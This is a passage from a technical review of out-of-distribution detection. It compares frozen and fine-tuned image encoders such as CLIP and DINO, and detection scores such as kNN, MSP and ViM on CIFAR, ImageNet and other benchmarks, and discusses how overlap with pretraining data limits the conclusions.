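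Both columns use the same labels and score, so only the encoder differs, and fine-tuning it helped every time. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, meaning that fine-tuning erases much of what the encoder had learned about the ImageNet classes. If they are right, losing pretrained information helps here, although it weakens far-OOD detection in narrow domains. They did not measure the forgetting, and they ran this test only on CIFAR-10.

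Changing the score also helps. On CIFAR-100 against the ImageNet classes, kNN on frozen DINO features scored 100.0%, compared with 56.6% for the probe with MSP. Some of that gain may only reflect blur, because the CIFAR images were enlarged from 32 pixels wide to 224. Blur cannot be the only reason, since kNN also raised MoCo v2 from 68.7% to 99.8% with Food-101 as ID data, and Food-101 images are much larger. But with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, where both datasets have the same small images, kNN scored 81.6% on the labelled ResNet, below MSP's 88.3%. ViM, which uses the logits as well as the features, scored about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100.0% on the ImageNet classes with all four ResNets.

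It is possible to list the classes an encoder saw in ImageNet, but not those in the web images used to train CLIP. Miyai and colleagues assume that CLIP has seen most kinds of natural photograph. On CIFAR-100 against the ImageNet classes, a probe on CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 68.0% with maximum softmax probability (MSP), while a ViT of the same size pretrained with ImageNet labels scored 93.4%. Using a frozen encoder pretrained on web-scale data therefore does not make up for a badly chosen detection score.

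Overlap also affects how far the strong frozen results for CLIP and DINOv3 generalise. Those encoders probably saw many frogs, ships and horses in pretraining, so a detector that recognises that a frog does not belong to CIFAR-100 is using features shaped partly by frogs. This doesn't matter if an operator's outliers will also be common subjects on the web, but it makes the results weaker evidence about outliers such as a new pathogen or a newly designed machine part. The genomics benchmark is closer to those cases because its test bacteria were absent from pretraining, and fine-tuning clearly helped on it.

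However, familiarity with a domain from pretraining is not enough for near-OOD detection. DINOv2 has presumably seen many butterflies, yet its frozen features separated held-out species from known ones barely better than chance. Detecting a new domain does not seem to require familiarity either. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays because they believed DINOv2 had seen neither X-rays nor colon slides, and the frozen encoder still told the two apart with an FPR95 of 0.1%.

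Overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD classes is less of a problem when comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder than when comparing different encoders, because both versions start from the same pretraining data. But if fine-tuning erases what the encoder learned about the OOD classes, overlap can still favour the frozen version. The few-shot benchmark has this problem too, because Tiny ImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet, and ImageNet-21k supplied labels for most of them. Measuring the effect directly would require pretraining the same network twice, once with the OOD classes and once without, and testing both before and after fine-tuning.
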